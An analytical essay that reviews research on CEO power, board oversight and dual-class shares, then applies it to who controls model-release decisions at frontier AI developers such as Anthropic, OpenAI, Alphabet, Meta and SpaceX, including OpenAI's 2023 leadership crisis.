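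Sonnenfeld and Tian, in their July 2026 article *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, defend founder control on different grounds. They argue that a dominant shareholder prevents a hired executive with no stake from running the company unchecked. That is a fair point about hired executives, but it leaves open who checks the dominant shareholder. They also cite Warren Buffett and the founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but these examples were chosen partly because they succeeded.

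Extra votes can also change a founder's appetite for risk. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka studied 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Where insiders then sold at least 2% of the company, the volatility of its earnings rose from below the industry's usual level to about that level, and its profitability improved. Insiders with less of their wealth at stake had less reason to be cautious. However, the companies that switched may have been the ones that expected to grow.

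Adams and Ferreira found no clear sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer, although the main argument against extra votes is that nobody can remove a founder who fails. Over the ten years after listing, the expected time in the job differed by seven weeks between founder-CEOs at dual-class and single-class companies. The confidence interval ran from six months shorter to nine months longer at dual-class companies.

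A 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman found a similar result for 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital. Excluding departures caused by takeovers, 7.0% of their chief executives left each year, compared with 7.6% at similar single-class companies. Poor performance led to departures about as often in both groups. But far fewer chief executives lost their jobs through takeovers at the dual-class companies, because buyers acquired only 16% of those companies, compared with 32% of the single-class ones.

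These averages are weak evidence about founders with a majority of votes, because the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60% of dual-class companies, according to a study by Field and Lowry of listings from 1988 to 2017. Aran and colleagues found no link between chief executives' own votes and departures, but in a sample of 79 companies they could easily have missed one. A founder who resigns as chief executive but keeps most of the votes also keeps control, because they can still choose the directors, who choose the next chief executive.

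## Whether boards, risk officers and laws restrain powerful CEOs

Most chief executives do not hold a majority of the votes, so a board can reject their plans or dismiss them. Some evidence suggests that this oversight helps. Powerful boards seemed to limit dominant chief executives' losses in Tang and colleagues' study of computer companies, and hubris was less closely linked to high acquisition premiums where boards were more vigilant.

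Reformers have usually asked for more independent directors, who do not work for the company and so have less to lose by opposing its chief executive. But they spend little time at the company and learn most of what they know about it from the chief executive they are supposed to oversee.

### Why a stricter board may know less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in a journal in 2007) models this problem. In the model, a company must choose one project from many. Directors can identify the best one only if they know which set of projects to investigate, and often only the chief executive can tell them. The chief executive prefers a slightly different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values making the decision.

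The chief executive first decides whether to share this information, and the board then decides how hard to monitor. If its monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses after hearing the board's advice. An informed board gives better advice, but it also monitors harder, because it gains more from taking over the decision. The chief executive therefore shares the information only if

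A ≥ I × e × (b − e)

where A is the gain from better advice, I is the board's independence (from 0 to 1) and b is the value the chief executive places on control. The average squared error that remains after the board's advice is e. Sharing the information raises the chance that the board takes over by I × e.

Suppose the best project could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chief executive always prefers one that is 0.05 lower. Without useful advice, the chief executive's estimate has an average squared error of 0.083. Advice from an informed board reduces this to 0.016, so A, the difference, is 0.067. If control is worth 8.5, the chief executive will be open with any board whose independence is 0.5 or less and will tell a more independent board nothing.

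Shareholders' expected loss is more than four times as large when the chief executive decides without useful advice. If the board has no source of information other than the chief executive, shareholders would do better to elect the friendlier board. Decisions also become more erratic when the chief executive withholds information from the board, so beyond some point a more independent board could increase the variability it was meant to reduce.

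In this example, the chief executive would hide information from the board only if control were worth over 60 times as much to them as better advice. The threshold is that high because, with the monitoring costs that Adams and Ferreira assume, even a fully independent and informed board takes control less than 2% of the time. Lower monitoring costs would reduce the threshold. The model explains how strict monitoring could backfire, but it does not establish that this happens often.

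Two-tier boards, used in some countries, remove the conflict between advising and monitoring. One board advises the chief executive and another monitors, so the chief executive can speak freely to the advisers. Adams and Ferreira conclude that rules requiring more independence can hurt shareholders under a single board but not under a two-tier one.

The argument for friendly boards depends on shareholders choosing the directors. A powerful chief executive who influences the choice will also want a friendly board, whether or not it leads to franker discussion. This makes comparisons between boards hard to interpret. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest in a survey that many board studies are best read as joint evidence about how companies select directors and what those directors do.

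### Experts under a powerful chief executive

Directors who understand accounts should be harder to mislead. *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness* (Lisic, Neal and colleagues, 2016) tested this on audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's financial reporting. Every committee in the sample was fully independent, so the study compared them by financial expertise. It took weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, as a sign of poor oversight, and measured CEO power with an index of ten characteristics.

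Companies whose committees had more expertise had fewer weaknesses when the chief executive had little power. This link faded steadily as the chief executive's power increased, and it disappeared under the most powerful chief executives. The pattern was more pronounced where the chief executive profited more from insider trading, and so had more reason to avoid scrutiny.

Alternatively, experts may find weaknesses that other directors would miss, and companies with powerful chief executives may have more weaknesses to find. The number of known weaknesses could then stay high even where the experts were doing their job.

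Lisic and colleagues report that the chief executive's involvement in selecting directors does not explain their result. But *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) reports that chief executives also influence appointments informally, partly through social ties with the directors who nominate new members. It found that effective accounting experts were less likely to chair the audit committee under a powerful chief executive, and found no evidence that the experts were avoiding these companies. Where companies lacked such experts, powerful chief executives tended to use their discretion over the accounts to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts.

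Powerful CEOs may therefore keep effective experts out of important positions and limit what the remaining experts achieve. Research that Brahma and Economou review also links CEO power to the appointment of directors with similar backgrounds, who may be slower to notice the CEO's mistakes.

### Risk officers at banks

Directors can get information from sources other than the chief executive. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who tracks risks across the business, and a board committee that oversees this work. Safety committees at AI developers have a similar purpose.

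*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) uses a six-part index to measure the strength of risk controls at 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

| Part of the index | Average in the sample |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% of bank-years |
| The risk officer has executive rank | 40.2% |
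| The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the CEO's total pay | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the risk committee has financial experience | 30.7% |
| The risk committee met more often than the average for that year | 43.9% |

They combined the six parts into an index using principal component analysis, which gives more weight to parts that tend to rise and fall together. The index leaves out whom the risk officer reports to, although an officer who can go directly to the board should be harder to silence.

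Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and higher share returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as Aldawsari did, by a share's average loss on its worst 5% of trading days. A score one standard deviation higher before the crisis was associated with losses about 11% smaller on those days.

It is less clear how the risk officers achieved this. Banks with higher scores at first appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the biggest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

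They found a similar but smaller effect on tail risk over the whole period from 1995 to 2010. The average loss on the worst days was 4.7%. A score one standard deviation higher in the previous year went with a loss of about 4.4% when they compared different banks, and about 4.1% when they compared each bank with itself over time.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more authority. The aftermath of Russia's 1998 financial crisis supports this explanation. Banks whose shares had the largest losses on their worst days that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli take this as a sign that a bank's attitude to risk changes slowly.

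Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any permanent differences in caution between banks. It cannot rule out that a bank became more cautious and therefore both promoted its risk officer and cut its risks. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that such changes could not account for the whole effect, though they acknowledge that the risk officer's influence is very hard to separate from a change in the bank's caution.

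The index also partly measures the chief executive, since a risk officer's relative pay can be high either because the officer is important or because the chief executive earns unusually little. Banks with long-serving chief executives had lower scores, so risk functions may be weakest where directors most need them. Some banks may also have appointed risk officers to satisfy regulators while leaving the real decisions to traders and other executives.

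An influential risk officer could protect people outside the bank as well as its shareholders. A 2009 study of mortgage lenders by Keys and others, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, found that borrowers were less likely to default where risk managers received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay.

### Executives who arrived before the CEO

Chief executives need other managers to carry out their decisions. A manager who thinks a plan is foolish can argue against it or put little effort into it, but one who owes the job to the chief executive may be reluctant to do either. In *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013) therefore counted top executives as independent if they had joined the company before the current chief executive was appointed.

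Landier and colleagues found that companies with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and that their shareholders earned lower returns after large acquisitions. Both results held when they controlled for board independence. Independent executives may therefore provide a check on the CEO that outside directors do not.

Poor performance could also explain why few independent executives remain. A board may hire a chief executive to rescue a struggling company, who then replaces most of the senior team. Profits would then be low because of the problems that led to the change. This explains the acquisition result less well, because a struggling company would not necessarily make worse acquisitions.

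Even where independent executives are a check, the chief executive can often remove them. Brahma and Economou describe research in which powerful chief executives laid off senior colleagues who had been at the company longer.

Strong executives below the chief executive do not necessarily make a company more cautious. In *The impact of subordinate executives' confidence and ability on corporate risk-taking*, Chowdhury, Masum and Xie studied 1,661 American companies from 2001 to 2019. They used two ratios to compare the executives just below the chief executive with the chief executive. The first compared their confidence, judged by the value of the stock options each had kept instead of exercising. The second compared their pay, which the researchers treated as a sign of ability and influence.

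Companies with higher combined scores took more risk. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 4% more volatility in profits and about 5% more in cash flows. These companies also spent more on equipment, research and advertising, and had higher market values. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that deputies are often younger and hope to run the company one day, so they press for investments that a short-sighted or cautious chief executive would avoid.

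The link between deputies' scores and risk was weaker at companies where the chief executive ranked in the top third for power. This evidence suggests that powerful chief executives can ignore colleagues who want the company to be bolder as well as those who urge caution.

The pay ratio makes these results hard to interpret, because it is close to an upside-down version of the CEO pay slice. The average deputy earned about 45% as much as the chief executive. With four deputies, that implies

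CEO pay slice = 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.45) ≈ 36%

which is close to the average of 35% that Bebchuk and colleagues found. A higher pay ratio means a smaller pay slice, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that the ratio by itself went with more volatile profits. Aldawsari and colleagues found the opposite for share returns, which were more volatile where the slice was larger. The index of CEO power that Chowdhury and colleagues used also includes the pay slice, so their tests cannot cleanly separate strong deputies from a weak chief executive.

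### Before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A new law can change many boards at once, including those whose chief executives would not have chosen the change. *Watching the Wolves* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required fully independent audit committees, and new stock exchange rules required most directors to be independent. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) uses these changes to test whether independent boards improve overconfident chief executives' decisions.

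In the 2014 version of the study, Banerjee and colleagues fitted equations of the form

outcome = a + b₁ × overconfidence + b₂ × overconfidence × after + controls + error

where "after" is 1 from 2002 onwards and 0 before. The link between overconfidence and the outcome is b₁ before the Act and b₁ + b₂ afterwards. For capital spending, b₁ was 1.88 and b₂ was −1.40, so the link shrank by about three-quarters. It shrank by a little under two-thirds when they compared each company with itself over time.

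Market risk also fell, but idiosyncratic risk barely changed. At companies whose chief executives were in the most overconfident quarter, the share's sensitivity to the market (β) fell by about 0.11 relative to other companies. If the market dropped 10%, their shares would fall about 1.1 percentage points less than before. Idiosyncratic risk fell by about 4% measured as variance, or about 2% as a standard deviation. Theories of concentrated decision-making are mostly about idiosyncratic risk, so the Act had little effect on the type of risk most relevant to them.

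Before the Act, overconfidence had no clear link to profits and little link to market value. Afterwards, companies with overconfident chief executives did better on both measures, paid higher dividends and made acquisitions with better long-term results. This suggests that the spending they cut had been mostly wasteful, although executives can also raise profits temporarily by postponing useful spending.

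The dot-com boom had recently ended, so many chief executives might have cut back without a new law. Banerjee and colleagues therefore looked at companies that already met the new requirements. Overconfident chief executives there went through the same crash but did not change in the same way. This is the strongest evidence that the rules made a difference, but it is not conclusive, because companies that had chosen independent boards early may have had less wasteful spending to cut.

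Investors can also sue. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, examines lawsuits that groups of shareholders bring over misleading statements or other misconduct. Companies with overconfident executives were more likely to face one, but less so after the Act. Overconfident chief executives also seemed to moderate their behaviour after a lawsuit, though by then investors had usually lost money.

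### Competition and the risks shareholders want

Competition can restrain a chief executive even if nobody on the board objects, because a company that makes expensive mistakes loses customers to its rivals. Brahma and Economou describe one study in which stronger competition reduced CEO power. They also describe a 2018 study by Sheikh in which powerful chief executives improved performance only in highly competitive markets.

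In 2019, Sheikh found that CEO power was associated with more risk-taking where competition and corporate governance were strong. If restraints simply lowered risk, one would expect the opposite. Competition and good governance may make it harder for a powerful chief executive to avoid risk for the sake of an easier job. A board that represents shareholders well will press for profitable risks, and a company that never tries anything new may fall behind its rivals.

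Less interesting explanations are also possible. Company results may vary more in competitive industries regardless of who is in charge, which would make any effect of CEO power easier to detect. Companies planning bold investments may also improve their governance first to reassure investors.

Still, other evidence suggests that governance moves risk towards the level shareholders want, which can mean raising it. Independent boards seem to have restrained overconfident chief executives after 2002. But Gormley and Matsa found that managers became too cautious when laws protected them from takeovers. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* models a board that maximises the company's value, and finds that it dismisses chief executives who are much too confident or much too timid.

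Whether governance encourages or restrains a bank's risk-taking also affects people outside the bank. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a bank's shares lost more on their worst days if institutions such as investment funds owned more of it, and less if its risk function was strong. Many people would regard both as signs of good governance, but large investors may favour gambles at deposit insurers' expense, while a risk officer's job is to prevent large losses.

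Suppose a project is equally likely to earn a company $30 million or lose it $10 million. If it fails, it will also do $40 million of damage to outsiders, which the company will not have to pay for. On average, the project gains shareholders $10 million but costs society $10 million. An independent, expert and fully informed board that cared only about shareholders would approve it. To stop it, someone would have to forbid it or make the company pay for the damage.

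## Who holds decision power at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers face a version of this problem whenever they decide whether to release a new model. The company earns money from a release, but other people would bear some of any harm the model does. Developers differ in who makes the decision and in who can dismiss that person.

The table shows the usual measures of CEO power for five frontier AI developers as of December 2026. SpaceX is included because it took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, early in 2026. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so its row describes Alphabet and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

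| Developer | Founder-CEO | Duality | Founders' votes | Who chooses the directors | Final say on releasing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (Dario Amodei) | No | 50.1% of general votes, shared by seven founders | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders' votes decide the rest | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Yes (Sam Altman) | No | Not enough to outvote the OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | CEO or a designate; a safety committee can halt a release |
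| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | No | No | Just over half, held by two founders* | In effect, the two founders | Internal review bodies* |
| Meta | Yes (Mark Zuckerberg) | Yes | About 61%* | In effect, Zuckerberg | A leadership team* |
| SpaceX | Yes (Elon Musk) | Yes | Nearly 85% | In effect, Musk | Unclear |

*As of 2025.

The standard indexes would be poor measures of these people's power. On the three-point scale that Adams and colleagues used, Musk scores only 1, for being a founder. He gets no points for concentrated titles or for being the sole insider, because SpaceX has a separate president, Gwynne Shotwell, who also sits on the board. Amodei also scores 1, although he has far less control over his company than Musk has over SpaceX. The CEO pay slice is also a poor measure for founders who take little pay. OpenAI reported paying Altman about $76,000 for 2023, far less than its leading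 researchers earned. It is more useful to ask who can remove whom at these companies.

### Founders whom nobody can outvote

Musk has the most secure position of the five. Tian and Sonnenfeld put his control of SpaceX at nearly 85%, through shares with extra votes. He cannot be removed from the board or his executive posts without his own vote, because only holders of the Class B shares can remove him and he owns about 91.6% of them (Whitehead and Nash, 2026, *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*).

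SpaceX is also a "controlled company", a stock exchange category for companies in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. This exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent board. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas, where shareholders need 3% of its shares to challenge the board in court. Whitehead and Nash value that stake at more than $50 billion.

Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair of Meta and held about 61% of its votes in 2025. He can elect the whole board alone, so directors who oppose him can argue or resign, but they can't win a shareholder vote that he contests. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, needs to own only about 13.5% of a company to hold 61% of its votes.

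Alphabet has a similar share structure, but it gives voting control to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, rather than to the chief executive. Together they held just over half of the votes in 2025, about a quarter each. Neither has been chief executive since 2019, though Brin later returned to work on the company's AI models. Sundar Pichai, the current chief executive, is a hired manager who keeps the job only as long as the founders support him, and someone else chairs the board. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-founded the original DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Being a founder gives him influence, but Alphabet's management can replace him.

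### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, describes a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. The seven co-founders hold this share through a jointly owned company.

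Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before this recent change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

The founders own far less of the company than 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same special share. Unlike ordinary shares with extra votes, the special share keeps its full voting weight however many new shares Anthropic issues.

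But Dario Amodei cannot cast these votes alone. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to cast them, the votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. Assuming each founder has an equal say, he and his sister Daniela, another co-founder, would need two of the other five to agree with them. The share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If those four agreed, they could in principle dismiss Amodei against the wishes of every founder. The founders, with 50.1% of the votes, decide the remaining three seats. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect anyone whom the founders and the trust both oppose.

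Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In late October 2026 one of the five seats was empty, and the others were held by the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. People with these backgrounds may judge an executive's honesty well, but they will probably depend on Anthropic's staff to explain a model's dangers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

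The trust has the right to appoint most directors, but its appointees form a majority only if it fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in October 2026. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including both Amodeis. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could win an evenly split vote until the trust used its right to fill the seat.

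It is also unclear who could take away the trust's powers. Fortune (2026) described in June a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors end the arrangement. The October analysis found no way in the charter to override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. After the filing, Mowshowitz read the new terms as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees are due to receive shares that carry votes on only a few matters. These accounts cover different dates and documents, so all could be accurate, but they make the trust look less secure than its four seats suggest.

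Anthropic counts as a company without duality because Daniela Amodei, rather than the chief executive, chairs the board. She is his sister and the company's president, a post that normally reports to the chief executive. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic, which is also a controlled company, used its exemption from the normal rules to put her on the committee that nominates directors. The board does have a lead independent director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Its safety and risk committee consisted of drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell.

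### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has wider formal powers than Anthropic's trust. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the Foundation, which holds 26% of the shares. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

The Foundation's power to choose the board comes from a separate "Class N" share rather than its 26% stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and keep that power. Bracy, whose coalition campaigned against the restructuring, adds that the share gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that the company's articles do not define.

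The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can also halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board without a vote.

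However, most of this independence depends on a few people, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Altman was on both boards when the new structure took effect. A chief executive who sits on the body that can dismiss the company's board may be able to influence that body, even without a majority. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she also thinks directors with both roles may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

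The attorney general can also enforce the commitments OpenAI made as a condition of its restructuring. No board at the other four developers provides such a check, though OpenAI's might not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement before listing its shares, and said Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

### The decision to release a model

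The power to approve a particular model is separate from the power to choose directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders assesses whether a model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision.

That rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks from its models. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written partly to meet European rules, keeps the older policy in use. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker still described Altman or a designate as the final decision-maker.

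The Safety and Security Committee can veto a release, but the release does not require its approval. If the committee is slow, divided or badly informed, the release goes ahead. The committee's inaction would delay the release only if its approval were required.

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It requires regular "Risk Reports" on Anthropic's models. Internal experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it, usually along with trusted outsiders. The two executives then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it, including deployment. They send their decision to the board and the trust afterwards.

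A second signature is a stronger check when the signer is independent of the chief executive. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Both are co-founders of the company. A co-founder may find it easier than a hired manager to refuse a chief executive, but is also likely to share many of the chief executive's beliefs about the company.

In one situation, the two executives' approval of a Risk Report is not enough, and the board and the trust must approve it too. This applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but wants to proceed because rivals' models already create most of the danger. Anthropic calls this comparison marginal risk analysis, and the extra approval is required if it plays a major role in the decision. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the same requirement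 in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Without the requirement, a company might use the comparison to excuse almost any release. But somebody must first judge that the comparison played a major role, and the experts who draft the report and the two executives who approve it are in the best position to shape that judgement.

In April, Anthropic (2026) also allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and required that the trust approve the reviewers. Both powers give the trust better information, but neither lets it block an ordinary release. Frazier found nothing in the listing document that explicitly requires management to take decisions about ordinary releases to the board.

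Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. Its published version history lists five versions that took effect between February and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The latest, version 3.4, was still current in December.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. A chief executive with this much influence can evidently stop releases as well as allow them, but the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants.

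In 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta gave groups the decision on whether to release a model. If a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, Google DeepMind's safety framework required internal governance bodies to find its safety case adequate before general release. Under Meta's framework, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. The groups at both companies worked under a chief executive who could normally overrule them. At SpaceX, the formal procedure matters less than at the other companies, because Musk can replace any executive or director who tries to hold back a model he wants to release.

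### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board had complete legal authority over its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but its attempt to remove him failed. A non-profit board of six controlled the company, and no investor could remove its directors. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, was chair. By the measures in the table, Altman was a founder with neither duality nor shareholder votes.

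On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair. The board had not prepared employees or investors for the decision and gave few details to support it.

Over the weekend, Altman's supporters organised. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

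Altman had won his job back by the following Tuesday. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. But Altman gave up his own board seat and accepted an investigation. He rejoined the board when the investigation ended in March 2024.

If CEO power means getting one's way despite the board's opposition, Altman had a great deal of it, but none of the usual proxies would have detected it. His power came from employees whom the company needed and who were free to leave. After the directors dismissed him, they could not make 700 people work for his successor. But employees' support is not purely a form of personal dominance, since they may have thought the board was making a mistake or wanted to protect the value of their shares.

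People involved disagree about why the board acted. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed the events for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The reviewers found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

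In 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In 2025, Sutskever confirmed in testimony for a lawsuit that he had written the outside directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said much of the material came from Murati.

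These accounts differ less than they appear to, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because they think he has misled them about safety, even if they have no objection to a particular product. The review makes it unlikely that, as some early reports suggested, the board was trying to stop a dangerous model. Safety may still have mattered, because a board that doubts what its chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety. Whether Altman misled the directors, and how seriously, remains in dispute.

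### Nvidia's board and Jensen Huang

The chipmaker Nvidia went through a leadership crisis in November 2026 with a very different result. Jensen Huang had co-founded the company and had always been its chief executive. He was the only executive on the board, so he would score 2 on Adams and colleagues' index, one more than Altman in 2023 or Musk today. But Nvidia has one class of shares, and Huang held under 4% of the votes.

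Steele (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals*, traces his departure to a *New York Times* story about two weeks earlier. It reported an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who had worked for an Nvidia customer. US officials reportedly believed that she was a spy. Reports also emerged of a relationship with an Nvidia executive.

Nvidia's board announced on Sunday 8 November that it would investigate. Huang resigned as chief executive, president and director that Thursday, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) also reported that the resignation took effect immediately. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily, and the board appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones. Nvidia had previously counted as a company without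 CEO duality only because it had no chair.

Whitehead and Nash attribute Huang's accountability to Nvidia's single share class, a form of oversight they think AI developers are abandoning. They are right that a board could not have forced Musk out in the same way. But voting power does not explain why Huang left and Altman returned, since neither had enough votes to protect himself. Nvidia's directors were responding to a public accusation that was easy to understand, and they had an experienced successor ready. OpenAI's directors gave a vague reason, and their interim chief executive sided with Altman.

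Huang also resigned, so nobody learned whether the board would have dismissed him or whether employees would have resisted. The dispute was about personal conduct and national security rather than a product. A board that acts quickly over a scandal may still defer to the same chief executive on business decisions, where it is less obvious who is right.

### What outsiders cannot see

Charters and safety policies show who has the right to decide, but little about how they use it. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because companies have to disclose so little. For example, Anthropic's trust agreement is private, so outsiders cannot check how secure the trust's powers are. They also do not know whether the trust or the board helped to decide on the November pause.

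No public record shows how often executives at any of the five developers have overruled safety staff. Anthropic promises to publish its Risk Reports with as few redactions as possible and to share fuller versions with many employees, who could raise concerns. But internal criticism of a draft goes to the executives, the board and the trust, not to the public. Anthropic also has channels for employees to report possible breaches of its policy, but overruling an expert would not normally be a breach because the policy gives executives the final decision.

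Even if developers published how often their chief executives overrule safety staff, the count alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose safety staff at one developer object to ten releases and are overruled twice, while staff at another object to two and are overruled both times. Both companies would report two overrulings, although staff won 80% of the disputes at the first and none at the second. A count of zero could also mislead, since people who expect to lose may stop objecting.

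The same uncertainty applies to a committee that never uses its veto. Managers may be fixing problems beforehand because they know the committee would stop an unsafe release, or the committee may be approving whatever managers propose. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to see what management first wanted to release, what the safety staff advised, and what changed before the decision.

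## What the corporate evidence implies for founder-led AI developers

Company results seem to vary most where a founder is in charge and executives have wide discretion. Frontier AI developers have both features, so their chief executives might make unusually good and unusually bad decisions, including about whether a model is safe to release. This is a reasonable guess, but the studies of CEO power measured share prices and profits, not accidents.

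### A young industry run by founders

A founder is chief executive at four of the five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX. In the large American companies studied by Fahlenbrach and by Adams and colleagues, a founder was chief executive in only about a tenth of firm-years.

These executives also have a lot of freedom. The industry has no agreed test of whether a model is safe, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe the leading companies as regulating themselves while the federal government stays "largely hands-off". The most similar companies in the corporate research are computer companies, where Tang and colleagues found extreme results under dominant chief executives.

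Competition may leave executives less freedom than this suggests. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. A developer that speeds up improves its own chance of winning, and it weighs the added risk to its own prospects but not to its rivals'. In the main example, three developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a limit on research that applied to all three, they would take 69 months.

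Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. But if competition determines how fast developers move, a hired manager would race as fast as a founder, and all the developers would behave alike. Results could then vary little between companies even though the danger to everyone was high.

Competition does not dictate every decision, however. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models only eleven days after its shares began trading.

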